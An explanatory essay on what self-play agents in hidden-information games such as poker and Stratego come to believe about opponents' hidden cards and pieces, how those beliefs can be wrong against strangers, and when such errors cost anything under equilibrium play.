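# Self-play in games with hidden information, and what it teaches an agent to believe wrongly about strangers

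## What does an agent come to believe about hidden cards and pieces by playing itself?

Hidden information is anything about a game that one player knows and another does not, such as the cards in an opponent's hand or the identity of a piece facing away from you. Go has none, since both players see every stone. Texas Hold'em poker has a lot, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that its players have to rely on probabilities, bluffing and reading what the others do.

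Many of the strongest programs for games with hidden information learned by self-play, in which the learning program (the agent) plays every seat. It plays millions of games against a copy of itself and shifts towards the decisions that led to wins. (Zhang and colleagues use the term a little more broadly, to include games against past versions of the agent.) Besides a way of playing, the agent learns to estimate what the other side probably holds after a given bet or move. Those estimates come entirely from games against itself, so they can be wrong when a person, or a program from another laboratory, bets and moves differently.

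### Situations a player cannot tell apart

Kuhn poker is a toy version of poker from 1950, played with a deck of three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip on the table and take one card. There is one round of betting, and a player who faces a bet must either call (match it) or fold (give up the chips on the table). If nobody folds, the higher card wins (Schmid, 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*).

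A player who holds the Queen and faces a bet cannot tell whether the bettor has the King, which beats the Queen, or the Jack, which loses to it. These two possibilities form an information set, the game theorists' term for a group of game states that the acting player cannot tell apart. A policy gives the probability of each action for every information set a player can face. The player's policy with the Queen might be to call one time in three, but it cannot be to call against the Jack and fold against the King, because the player has to act without knowing which card the bettor holds.

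Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, use dice to show that the size of an information set depends on the observer. Two players each roll two dice, showing one and hiding the other. A player sees three of the four dice, so six states remain possible. An onlooker who sees only the two public dice must consider 36 states.

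A belief is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to those possible states, given what it has observed. In the dice game, each of the six states gets 1/6 because nobody has chosen anything yet. The Queen's case is harder because another player has chosen to bet. A player may bet more often with a King than with a Jack, and how much more often depends on the player.

### Where the opponent's policy enters

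Bayes' rule turns an observed action into a belief. Write h for a possible hidden fact. Then

P(h | actions) ∝ P(h) × P(the opponent's policy takes those actions, given h)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". We calculate the right-hand side for every possible h, then divide each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The factor P(h) is how likely the hidden fact was before anybody acted, and the other factor describes the opponent.

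The rest of this discussion uses a simplified version of the Queen's predicament to keep the arithmetic easy. The pot is 1, and there are two players, a bettor and a caller. The bettor has a strong hand or a weak hand, each with probability 1/2. With a strong hand, the bettor always bets 1. With a weak hand, the bettor bluffs by betting 1 with probability b, and otherwise checks (bets nothing) and loses. The caller has a middling hand that beats only the weak one.

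Suppose the caller sees a bet. A strong hand contributes 1/2 × 1 to the sum and a weak hand contributes 1/2 × b, so

P(weak | bet) = (b/2) / (1/2 + b/2) = b / (1 + b)

After a check there is nothing left to estimate, since only weak hands check. For a bet, everything hangs on b. Over 1,000 deals the numbers come out like this:

| b, the share of weak hands that bet | Bets from strong hands | Bets from weak hands | P(weak) after a bet |
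|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 1/11 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 1/2 |

The rate b = 1/2 is the bettor's part of the equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. With these stakes, a caller facing that rate does equally well by calling or folding.

Two callers with the same middling hand can face the same bet and disagree about how likely it is to be a bluff. One learned the game against a bettor who bluffs with half of all weak hands, and puts the chance of a bluff at 1/3. The other learned against a bettor who bluffs with one weak hand in ten, and puts the chance at 1/11. Both calculated correctly, and their estimates differ by a factor of almost four only because the bettors they learned against bluff at different rates.

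A caller also can't stay neutral by leaving b out. A caller who still believes 1/2 after the bet has in effect made the rather bold assumption that b = 1, meaning that the bettor bluffs with every weak hand.

If the bettor holds a strong hand, b describes what this player would have done with different cards, but the caller still needs b to form a belief. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to hidden-information games in general. The value of a decision depends both on the policies the players have used so far and on those they "counterfactually would have used", because both affect the probabilities over what is hidden. In chess, by contrast, how the players reached the current position hardly matters.

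A thought experiment by Brown and colleagues shows what players would need to form exactly correct beliefs about hidden cards. Two players each receive one card from a deck of 52, but only a referee may look at the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of folding, calling or raising for each card they might hold, which makes 156 numbers. The referee looks at the player's real card and draws an action from the matching probabilities. Both players can then apply Bayes' rule to both hands and arrive at the same, correct beliefs. Brown and colleagues call this game strategically identical to the ordinary one, *on the assumption that all players know one another's policies*.

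Much depends on that assumption. Game theorists make it routinely, and Brown and colleagues mention one argument for it, that an adversary would eventually work out an agent's policy over repeated play. That may be true in a long match, but it does not help much with the opening hands against a stranger. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a human opponent announces nothing, so the agent does not know the true distribution over that opponent's cards, and they take up the problem separately. In self-play, the assumption holds automatically because the agent is its own opponent and its own policy sets the opponent's bluffing rate.

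### Stratego, where the opponent also picks the starting position

In the betting example, the shuffle sets the prior in Bayes' rule, and the opponent's policy affects only the likelihood. In the board wargame Stratego, the prior also depends on the opponent's policy, because players choose where to place their hidden pieces.

Each player has 40 pieces and arranges them in secret on the four rows nearest to them, on a board of ten squares by ten. This secret arrangement is the setup. The players then take turns to move one piece. A piece that moves onto an enemy piece starts a battle, which reveals the identity of both and removes at least one of them, usually the one of lower rank. Whoever captures the enemy Flag wins. Sokota and colleagues put the number of possible configurations at over 10³³, against 1,326 possible hands in Texas Hold'em. Their program Ataraxos, which beat the most decorated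 human player of the game, is the main example of self-play in Stratego below. (The journal *Nature* carried the work in its issue of 1 October 2026, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*.)

The opponent chooses the setup rather than drawing it from a shuffled deck, so P(h), the probability before anybody has moved a piece, already depends on the opponent's policy. Brown and colleagues give a small example of the same situation, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever somebody plays Scissors. If player 1 chooses first and player 2 then chooses without looking, player 2 faces three states that look alike. At equilibrium player 1 plays Rock and Paper 40% of the time each and Scissors 20%, and player 2's correct belief is exactly those percentages. If player 1 played Scissors more often, the correct belief would be different.

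In Stratego, the probability that a given starting square holds the Flag depends on how the opponent chooses a setup, not on the rules alone. If the opponent chose setups uniformly at random, each of the 40 starting squares would hold the Flag with probability 1/40, including those in the front row. If the opponent always puts the Flag in the back row, the ten squares there have an average probability of 1/10 and the other thirty have a probability of zero.

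The opponent's later moves need the same kind of interpretation. Suppose a hidden piece retreats from a Colonel that has already been revealed. If this opponent only retreats pieces that would lose the fight, the retreat shows that the piece is weak. If this opponent sometimes retreats the Marshal, the highest rank, to draw the Colonel forward, the retreat is much weaker evidence. Each further move adds another such factor to Bayes' rule, and a game can have many moves. In training, Ataraxos played 208 billion steps in 163 million finished games, or nearly 1,300 steps a game. Over that many steps, errors in the assumed policy can accumulate or partly cancel.

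Sokota and colleagues give Ataraxos inputs that separate the consequences of the rules from players' habits. For every square, the network that chooses the moves receives the probability of each of the 12 piece types, calculated with Bayes' rule *on the assumption that the opponent picked both setup and moves uniformly at random*. These probabilities reflect what follows from the rules, for instance that a piece which has moved is neither a Bomb nor the Flag, and contain nothing about anyone's style. The network also receives a record of which pieces have threatened others, run from a threat, or passed up a chance to attack. The inputs don't include what running from a Colonel implies about a piece, so the network can only learn that from games, all of which it plays against itself.

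### Beliefs that a network states

A program can't apply Bayes' rule to 10³³ configurations one by one, but self-play offers a shortcut. The program controls both sides, so it has a record of every hidden piece's true identity. Sokota and colleagues use those records to train a belief network, a neural network that only outputs probabilities for the hidden facts.

The belief network of Ataraxos learns from games that the program's finished policy plays against itself. At every position, the network receives what one player could see at that moment, and training adjusts it to give more probability to the true types of the other player's hidden pieces. The network predicts those pieces one at a time, row by row. Each prediction takes the earlier ones into account because the pieces are not independent: once one of them is the Flag, no other can be. To draw a complete guess at the enemy army,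 the program goes through the board once, sampling a type for each hidden piece.

It may not be obvious that this procedure ends up anywhere near Bayes' rule, since no step of it mentions the opponent's policy. The betting example shows why it does. Let an agent whose own bluffing rate is 1/2 play itself for 1,000 hands, and train a belief network on the hands in which somebody bet. There are 750 of these, 250 with a weak hand behind the bet and 500 with a strong one. Suppose the network answers "weak" with probability q. The training score, the total log-probability of the truth, is

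250 × ln q + 500 × ln(1 − q)

and this is highest where 250/q = 500/(1 − q), that is, at q = 1/3. The table above gives the same figure. The network has not calculated anything about bluffing. It has matched a frequency, and the frequency has the bluffing rate baked into it. Had the agent bluffed at a rate of 0.1, the same network with the same training would have settled on 50 out of 550, or 1/11.

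An explicit belief of this kind estimates how often, *in the agent's games against itself*, a hidden fact went with these observations. Sokota and colleagues describe their network as approximating the posterior of the self-play policy, where "posterior" means the belief after the evidence is in. Because a real network has limited size and is trained on some positions rarely or never, its estimates of even the self-play frequencies will be somewhat off.

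The correct belief also changes during self-play, because the agent's bluffing rate, b, changes as the agent improves. A belief network trained when b was 0.8 would be out of date once b had fallen to 1/2. Sokota and colleagues avoid this by training their belief network only on games played with the final policy.

### Beliefs that a network does not state

Many self-trained networks do not output estimates of the hidden cards or pieces. The move network of Ataraxos outputs a forecast of the result (win, loss or draw) and a probability for each legal move, but it does not output "this piece is probably a Bomb". People who work with such networks still talk about what the networks assume or expect, and there is a decent reason for doing so.

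If the caller has no belief network, it learns from self-play only how well a call turns out on average after a bet. That average is taken over the same 750 hands and rises with the share of weak hands among them, so an onlooker who knows the stakes could work out the share from the average. If the agent's own bluffing rate changes from 1/2 to 0.1, the learned average drops, just as it would for a careful reasoner who had revised the chance of a bluff from 1/3 to 1/11. The hidden-card probabilities that would explain the network's values and actions can be called its implicit belief.

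The phrase needs care because it is an inference from behaviour. The network may contain nothing that corresponds to a probability of weakness. It may have learned something closer to "bets are bad news", without representing cards at all. Actions alone also reveal very little about the estimate. With these stakes, always folding is sensible for any caller who puts the chance of a bluff below 1/3, so it does not distinguish an estimate of 1/11 from one of 1/5. A value forecast narrows the range of possible estimates more than an action does, but only if we trust the forecast to be accurate about everything else.

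Sokota and colleagues reason this way at one point. They ran trials with parts of the training switched off to see what each part contributed. In one run, the program drew its setups uniformly at random instead of learning them, and its improvement curve flattened. They attribute this both to random setups being weak and to the move network learning to make "bad assumptions" about its opponents' pieces. The second explanation is a claim about implicit belief, and it is quite plausible, since a network that has only met randomly scattered armies has had no chance to learn where a sensible player hides the Flag. But the evidence is playing strength in a single training run, which doesn't show how much of the damage came from the weak setups and how much from the assumptions.

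Researchers have looked for beliefs about hidden cards in the internal activity of language models. These models learn mostly from text rather than self-play, so the results are only a warning about self-play agents. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play several games, including a version of Kuhn poker enlarged to three players and 20 cards. They trained a simple linear model, called a probe, to predict an opponent's hidden card from the language model's internal activity just before it acted. The probe predicted the card better than the language model did when asked, so the internal activity contained information missing from the model's answers. The models also made poor use of this information when they played. Sobotka and colleagues estimate that playing optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs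 in about 95% of games. Anyone who inferred the models' beliefs from their betting would therefore have got them wrong.

A model can also learn to play better without learning to report the belief that good play seems to require. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek against algorithms whose beliefs and action probabilities were known exactly. Extra training on recorded games improved one model's scores, those of Qwen2.5-7B, in both roles against an opponent that models how others learn. But when the trained model was asked what the opponent believed, its answers had an average squared error of 0.016, worse than the 0.011 it would have got by always answering "50%". The belief test covered only six short matches and used a different format from live play, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

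In a network trained only on the outcomes of one game, information may be more closely tied to action than it is in a language model. This is a guess, and checking it would require probing a self-play network. Until someone does, "the move network assumes that the Flag is in the back row" is best read as shorthand for the observation that the network plays, and rates its chances, much as a good player would if the Flag were usually there.

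## In what ways can those beliefs be wrong about a stranger?

Suppose an agent has finished training and now faces someone whose policy played no part in it. Its belief about the hidden cards or pieces is false if the probabilities differ from the frequencies that this opponent's policy produces. To see where the difference comes from, it helps to write Bayes' rule with odds. For two possible hidden facts, h₁ and h₂,

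odds after the actions = starting odds × ratio for action 1 × ratio for action 2 × …

Each ratio is the probability that the opponent takes the action given h₁, divided by the probability given h₂. A self-trained agent has in effect learned the starting odds and the ratios from its own policy, and a stranger's can be different. Some actions have no ratio because the agent never takes them, whatever it holds.

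### Starting probabilities

In Texas Hold'em, the starting odds are the same for every stranger. A champion and a beginner are both dealt a pair of aces once in 221 deals on average. An agent can calculate these odds from the rules, so if its belief about a stranger's hand is wrong later, it has misread the betting.

Stratego players choose how to arrange their hidden pieces, so an agent trained through self-play starts with probabilities based on its own setups. Sokota and colleagues report that Ataraxos encloses its Flag in Bombs about two-thirds of the time. A belief network trained on those games should start a match by assigning about a one-in-three chance that the enemy Flag is not enclosed, even against a player who always encloses it.

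Players also noticed that, compared with humans, Ataraxos more often puts the Flag in a back corner, strong pieces near the front, and Bombs in the third and fourth rows. Its starting probabilities are therefore probably off for a human army in all these respects, although the evidence is players' impressions rather than a count of human setups.

An agent can also have the right probability for every square and still be wrong about how the pieces' positions are related. Suppose that in Stratego self-play the Flag is on the same side as a cluster of Bombs 90% of the time, but a stranger puts the cluster on the other side half the time as a decoy. Self-play opponents and the stranger both use left and right equally often, so before the first move the agent is correct to give the Flag a 50% chance of being on either side. After a few battles reveal the Bombs on the left, the agent gives the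 Flag a 90% chance of being there too, when the true probability is still 50%.

An error in the agent's starting odds persists as evidence accumulates. If the starting odds are off by a factor of four, the updated odds are still off by a factor of four after ten moves that the agent reads perfectly. The error stops mattering only once the evidence is overwhelming, for instance when a battle reveals the piece.

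### Misread actions

In the betting example, a caller who is used to bluffs from half of all weak hands misjudges a stranger who bluffs with only one in ten, and the error multiplies with each bet. If there is a second round of betting with the same hands and the same bluffing rates, the self-taught caller puts the odds that the hand is weak at 1 to 4 after two bets, a probability of 1/5. The correct odds for this stranger are 1 to 100, a probability of 1/101. The caller's odds are too high by a factor of 5 after one bet and 25 after two.

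The agent makes its worst errors when it is certain. In its own games a strong hand always bets, so a check proves that the hand is weak. A stranger might instead check a fifth of strong hands as a trap and bluff with half of the weak ones. In 1,000 deals, half of them strong, 100 strong hands and 250 weak hands would check, so 2/7 of the checks would hide a strong hand. The agent gives this possibility a probability of zero, and later evidence can't raise it, because each update multiplies the odds by a ratio and zero times any number is zero.

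Stratego experts described several ways Ataraxos plays differently from people. It uses some bluffs more sparingly than they do, and others that they consider far too risky. It also tends to keep its Scouts, weak pieces that can cross the board in one move, until late in the game. A belief network trained on its games would therefore presumably overestimate the chance that a human's hidden piece is a Scout at that stage. Sokota and colleagues don't report testing this, but it would be easy to do with records of human games.

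People learn something from how long an opponent thinks before a move. Ataraxos does not receive thinking times as input, so it cannot misread a pause, but it cannot learn from one either. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, partners can also misread each other's hints if they learned different conventions.

### Positions that self-play never reaches

Give the bettor one more option, a tiny bet of 0.1 into the pot of 1. At equilibrium the caller calls every tiny bet. A strong hand then wins 1.1 by betting tiny, against an average of 1.5 from the ordinary bet, which the caller calls half the time. A weak hand loses 0.1 by betting tiny, against nothing from a check. A well-trained bettor therefore never makes the tiny bet with either hand, and Bayes' rule gives

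P(weak | tiny bet) = (1/2 × 0) / (1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 0) = 0/0

which has no value. A neural network outputs a number anyway. It may treat the tiny bet like an ordinary one and return 1/3, or it may return 0.9. Neither figure has any data behind it.

Beliefs about a bet the agent almost never makes in self-play are only a little more reliable than beliefs about one it never makes. Suppose strong and weak hands are equally common, and the agent makes a tiny bet by mistake once in 10,000 times with a strong hand and three times in 10,000 with a weak one. A million deals then contain 50 tiny bets from strong hands and 150 from weak ones, so the agent should believe that a tiny bet signals a weak hand with probability 3/4. This is correct for the agent's own mistakes, but it is no guide to a stranger who makes the tiny bet on purpose, say to tempt the caller when holding a strong hand.

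Stratego allows so many setups that nearly every one a stranger chooses will be new to the agent. The finished training games of Ataraxos contained at most 326 million setups, a tiny fraction of those possible. A network can generalise from similar setups, but its beliefs can go wrong when training contained nothing like the stranger's.

Training under different rules can also leave gaps in what an agent has seen. Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos with a rule that declares a draw after 100 moves without a battle, because this gave better results than the 200-move rule of the website where it later played. Positions that follow 150 moves without a battle therefore can't occur in training. The network receives the count as a fraction of the limit, so 150 such moves in a real match look like 75 in a training game. This rescaling is sensible, but it relies on opponents who have shuffled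 pieces for 150 moves hiding the same things as opponents who have done so for 75.

They also trained the belief network with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training (a fifth of them in this case), to prepare it for unfamiliar opponents, particularly humans. Dropout discourages a network from relying on any single clue, which may make its guesses in unfamiliar positions less erratic, but it adds no information about what people hide in those positions.

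### How training narrows the agent's experience

An untrained agent plays more or less at random, so it sees a wide variety of positions. As it improves, it stops using the setups and moves that lose, and the positions that follow from them disappear from its games. Researchers track this with entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its choices. During Ataraxos's training, the entropy of both setups and moves fell throughout.

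Sokota and colleagues slowed the fall in the program's entropy by giving it a bonus for varied setups and a penalty for straying far from random moves. They reduced both over time, to about a sixteenth of their initial strength by the ten-thousandth round of training. When the bonus and penalty shrank too fast, the program improved quickly for a while, then its entropy collapsed. After that, it could learn little more and was often easy to exploit.

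Hidden information limits this narrowing somewhat. A strong Stratego policy needs a good deal of randomness and never settles on one setup, because opponents could otherwise learn where the Flag is. But the agent varies its play only among options it rates as worth playing. Its self-play games also last much longer than games between humans and end in draws far more often, which suggests that it trains on a rather different mixture of positions from those it meets against people.

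Self-play does correct some mistaken beliefs about rare actions. A caller facing the tiny bet should call if the chance of a weak hand is at least 1/12, since calling risks 0.1 to win 1.1. If the agent's caller side puts the chance at 1/20, it will fold. As long as the bettor side still tries a tiny bet occasionally, it will learn that weak hands can win the pot this way. It will then bluff more, the caller side will face many weak hands behind tiny bets, and the caller side's estimate will rise.

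If the estimate is instead 3/4, the caller side calls, the tiny bet is unprofitable, and the bettor side stops making it. The estimate can then stay at 3/4 for the rest of training, even if every stranger who makes a tiny bet has a strong hand. Self-play pushes the agent to correct a false belief only when its other side can profit from that belief.

A separate belief network gets no correction either, because a position that never occurred adds nothing to its training score.

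### Beliefs that no observation contradicts

Game theorists worked on this problem well before anyone trained neural networks by self-play. In an ordinary equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response, meaning the policy that scores highest against what the others do, and everyone is right about what the others would do in every situation. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, relaxed the second condition. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player still plays a best response to their own beliefs about the others, but these beliefs only have to be correct about situations that actually come up. The players can repeat the game forever without seeing anything that contradicts them. ("Beliefs" here are about the opponent's policy. Beliefs about hidden cards follow from them through Bayes' rule.)

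Two people might play the betting game every evening. The bettor is convinced that the caller would call any tiny bet, so never makes one. The caller would actually fold, so the bettor passes up an easy profit with every weak hand, and nothing that happens at the table will ever reveal the mistake. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such beliefs about untried play "superstitions".

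Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) explain that wrong beliefs about untried actions can persist even when players observe how every game ended. This applies to self-play, where the program has a full record of both hands, including folded ones.

An onlooker might not notice these wrong beliefs either. The two players above make exactly the bets and calls of an ordinary equilibrium, and differ from it only in what they would do after a tiny bet. The 1993 paper contains a general result of this kind. *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium* later disproved one of that paper's theorems with a counterexample, but confirmed a corollary for games in which everyone can tell who departed from the expected play. In those games, under certain conditions on beliefs, self-confirming play has the same outcomes as an ordinary equilibrium. Two players can always tell which of them departed, so we could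 watch a self-trained agent play itself for a long time and see nothing wrong.

Sequential equilibrium, which the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson defined in 1982, is a stricter condition. It specifies a belief at every information set, reached or not, and requires each player's policy to be optimal from there on, given that belief. The beliefs must also be consistent. If every player makes every possible mistake with a small probability, Bayes' rule gives a belief at every information set. Consistent beliefs are the limit of these beliefs for some choice of mistake probabilities that shrink to zero.

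If strong hands make the tiny bet by mistake with probability ε and weak hands with probability 3ε, the chance of a weak hand is 3ε/(ε + 3ε) = 3/4, however small ε becomes. If weak hands make the mistake with probability ε² instead, the chance is ε²/(ε + ε²), which shrinks to zero. So consistency by itself allows any belief about the tiny bet. Optimality rules out any belief that puts the chance of a weak hand below 1/12, because a caller who held it would fold, and weak hands would then start making the tiny bet. Consistency restricts beliefs more in larger games. For example, it prevents a player from treating a surprising bet as direct evidence about cards the bettor has never seen.

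Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine tightened self-confirming equilibrium in another way, by letting players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs to predict how those opponents would respond in positions that play doesn't usually reach. This seems reasonable against a stranger who wants to win, but it helps less if the stranger misjudges how to do so.

Self-play fits these definitions only in part. As in self-confirming equilibrium, experience corrects beliefs only about situations that play reaches. But an agent that controls both sides can look up the other side's plan, which human rivals can't do. When Ataraxos searches, it tries every legal move, including those it would hardly ever choose, and simulates the replies with its own network. A program like this could discover that its caller side folds to tiny bets. However, it would be learning how it would reply itself, and a stranger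 may reply differently.

Training also produces occasional slips like those in sequential equilibrium, because the penalty for straying from random moves keeps some probability on every legal action. In the betting game, a tiny bet earns 0.1 less than the best option with a weak hand and 0.4 less with a strong one. The agent would therefore probably slip more often with weak hands and learn to treat a tiny bet as a sign of weakness. That belief could be wrong about a stranger, whose tiny bets need not be slips.

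Self-confirming equilibrium also does not explain most of the errors that come from wrong starting odds and misread actions. It describes players who keep meeting the same opponents and therefore have correct beliefs about common situations. Against a new opponent, the agent can be wrong about an ordinary bet that it has seen a hundred million times.

### Go programs go wrong with nothing hidden

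A self-trained agent can also misjudge a position in which it sees everything. The clearest case comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), in which Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They let the adversary consult its opponent's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play, but it loses to human amateurs.

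The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then capturing the whole ring. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

KataGo misjudges who is winning. This is not a false belief in the sense used here, since Go has no hidden facts. More computation helps, since search can find the capture, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when searching 10 million positions per move.

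In a game such as Stratego the two faults can occur together, and a bad move alone does not show which of them caused it. One could separate them by giving the agent correct probabilities for this particular opponent's hidden pieces. If its decisions improve, the belief was at fault. If it still misjudges the position, it has a problem like KataGo's. (Simply revealing the pieces would be too generous a test, because any competent player does better with full information.)

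The two faults may well share a cause. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with the dangerous ring. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a later network that examined only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, which now examined 4,096 positions per move, using a variation of its original strategy.

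Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender beat the earlier attackers in most games, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. They also built a Go program using a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, which lost 78% of its games to an adapted attacker. Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, they suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent whose only opponent has exactly its own strength and way of reasoning may stop exploring too early. They did not test this explanation directly, and they acknowledge that the cause could be deep learning more generally.

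A stranger can make an agent's beliefs about hidden information wrong without trying to. A Stratego player who prefers different setups from those the agent expects makes its probabilities wrong before the first move. The ring weakness in KataGo, by contrast, took a determined attacker to find. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many amateurs and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

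## When does a false belief cost the agent anything?

There is a good argument that false beliefs about strangers do no harm in two-player zero-sum games, such as Stratego or poker between two people, where one player wins whatever the other loses. Self-play, if it works, ends at an equilibrium, and in these games an equilibrium policy guarantees a certain average result against every possible opponent. An agent with such a policy therefore doesn't need to know its opponent, and can be wrong about the hidden cards without losing that guarantee.

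The guarantee is a theorem, so the doubts are about how strong it is and whether self-play produces a policy that it covers.

### What an equilibrium policy guarantees

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. Write u(π₁, π₂) for player 1's average winnings when the two players use the policies π₁ and π₂. Then

max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of u(π₁, π₂) = v

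On the left, player 1 commits to a policy first, and an opponent who knows the policy (but not the cards) picks the most damaging reply. On the right, player 2 commits first. Both sides equal v, the value of the game, so a player who chooses well loses nothing by revealing the policy in advance. Schmid shows that in two-player zero-sum games the policies that secure v in the worst case are exactly the equilibrium policies. Someone who follows them and plays each seat equally often can't lose on average.

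In the betting example, let c be the probability that the caller calls a bet. A strong hand wins the pot of 1, plus another 1 if the caller calls, which averages 1 + c. A weak hand that bluffs wins 1 if the caller folds and loses 1 if the caller calls, which averages 1 − 2c. A weak hand that checks wins nothing. Since half the hands are strong, the bettor wins, and the caller concedes, an average of

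½ × (1 + c) + ½ × b × (1 − 2c)

If the caller calls half the time, 1 − 2c is zero and b drops out of the formula. The caller then concedes 0.75 a hand whatever the bettor does, which is the value of this game.

| Conceded per hand | b = 0 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller always folds | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Caller calls half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
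| Caller always calls | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The self-taught caller's belief of 1/3 is badly wrong against a stranger with b = 0.1, for whom the true figure is 1/11. The guarantee still holds because the policy "call half the time" does not depend on that belief.

The same holds in larger games. The agent's beliefs become false when a stranger plays differently from the agent's own copies, but if the agent and its copies are at an equilibrium, the stranger gains nothing by doing so. A stranger who follows a different equilibrium does the agent no harm either, because in two-player zero-sum games any equilibrium policy for one seat forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other.

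### Winnings the agent forgoes

The guarantee is only a minimum, and an agent that knew its opponent could often do better. Against an opponent with b = 0.1, a caller who always folds concedes only 0.55 pots a hand. One who calls half the time concedes 0.20 more, or an extra 200 pots over 1,000 hands. That difference matters if the agent's aim is to win as much as possible, but not if its aim is only to avoid being beaten.

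A near-equilibrium player can miss out on most of what it could win from a weak opponent. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) matched a near-equilibrium policy against a poorly trained agent that was even easier to exploit than a player who acts at random. In Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck, the near-equilibrium policy won only 30% of what a best response would have won. In the bluffing game Liar's Dice, it won 87%. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case, because a player who picks each option a third of the time only breaks even against someone who always plays Rock.

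To win more than the guaranteed amount, the agent has to act on an estimate of the opponent, which puts the guarantee at risk. For example, a player who always folds to a bet loses the whole pot each time once the opponent starts betting every hand.

### Why a correct belief is not enough to play well

Suppose a caller sees a bet and believes that the hand behind it is weak with probability p. Calling wins 2 (the pot and the bet) if the hand is weak and loses 1 if it is strong, so a call is worth

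2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

compared with 0 for a fold. At the equilibrium belief of 1/3, this is exactly zero, so a caller who trusts that belief might as well call every time. Against the bettor who bluffs with one weak hand in ten, this caller concedes 0.95 a hand. One can check the figure another way: the bettor bets on 55% of hands, each call then loses 8/11 on average, and 0.55 × 8/11 = 0.40, which comes on top of the 0.55 that folding would have conceded.

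So a belief that did no harm to one caller leaves another with 0.20 less per hand than the guarantee, and 0.40 less than always folding. Small errors in the estimate also change the second caller's play sharply, because calling looks better every time at an estimate of 0.34 and folding looks better every time at 0.32.

The right calling rate is one half because that makes bluffing worthless, setting 1 − 2c to zero, so it doesn't depend on the caller's belief. Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, listed this need for randomisation among the issues that arise only when players hide information. An agent keeps its protection as long as it plays the probabilities it learned in training, but it can lose that protection if it works out the best action afresh from its belief, as some programs do when they search.

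### Equilibrium play after a mistake

An equilibrium policy can also fail to exploit a correct belief. Suppose the rules let the bettor turn the hand face up before betting 1. Doing this with a weak hand is a blunder, because the caller can see that calling wins. But a caller who folds to half of these bets still has an equilibrium policy. The bettor who shows a weak hand and bets wins 1 half the time and loses 1 half the time, which averages zero, the same as checking, so the caller keeps the guarantee. Against a stranger who makes the blunder anyway, each fold gives up 2 compared with calling.

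MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024), a set of lecture notes, explains that equilibrium policies are optimised only against the strongest possible opponent and are "completely indifferent" to positions that arise only through a mistake. Its example is a game called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles an ordinary deck, and the first player can either end the game or offer the second player a prize for guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades. The first player should end the game. The second player then never has to guess, so the equilibrium doesn't constrain the guess. It may well be "ace of spades", which is right once in 52 deals.

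Game theorists deal with this by refining the definition of equilibrium. Miltersen and Sørensen, who also invented Guess-the-Ace, show how to calculate one such refinement, the quasi-perfect equilibrium, in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (2007). Roughly, a player's policy in a quasi-perfect equilibrium must be the best reply even after an opponent slips, assuming that opponents slip with some tiny probability. Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is also a sequential equilibrium. *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* adapts the idea to a match between a machine that never errs and an opponent who might.

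A refinement determines the right response to the face-up blunder, since the caller can see the card. It is less conclusive about the tiny bet of 0.1, because the right response depends on which hands the stranger is assumed to hold. Suppose the policy always calls tiny bets and this stranger makes them only with strong hands. Each call loses 1.1 where a fold would have lost 1, so the false belief costs 0.1. But the stranger's mistake was larger. An ordinary bet would have won 1.5 on average with these hands, so the caller still loses 0.4 less than at equilibrium.

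### Three players, or a partner

The guarantee requires exactly two players with opposed interests. In one three-player game, each player chooses Heads or Tails at the same time. A player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If all three match, nobody pays. Everyone choosing at random is an equilibrium, in which each player breaks even on average.

Suppose an agent with this equilibrium policy plays against two strangers who both always choose Heads. They needn't be conspiring, and may just have the same habit. The agent chooses Tails half the time and pays 2 each time it does, so it loses an average of 1 per round. If it had known their habit, it would have chosen Heads and lost nothing, so its false belief costs it money and its equilibrium policy does not protect it.

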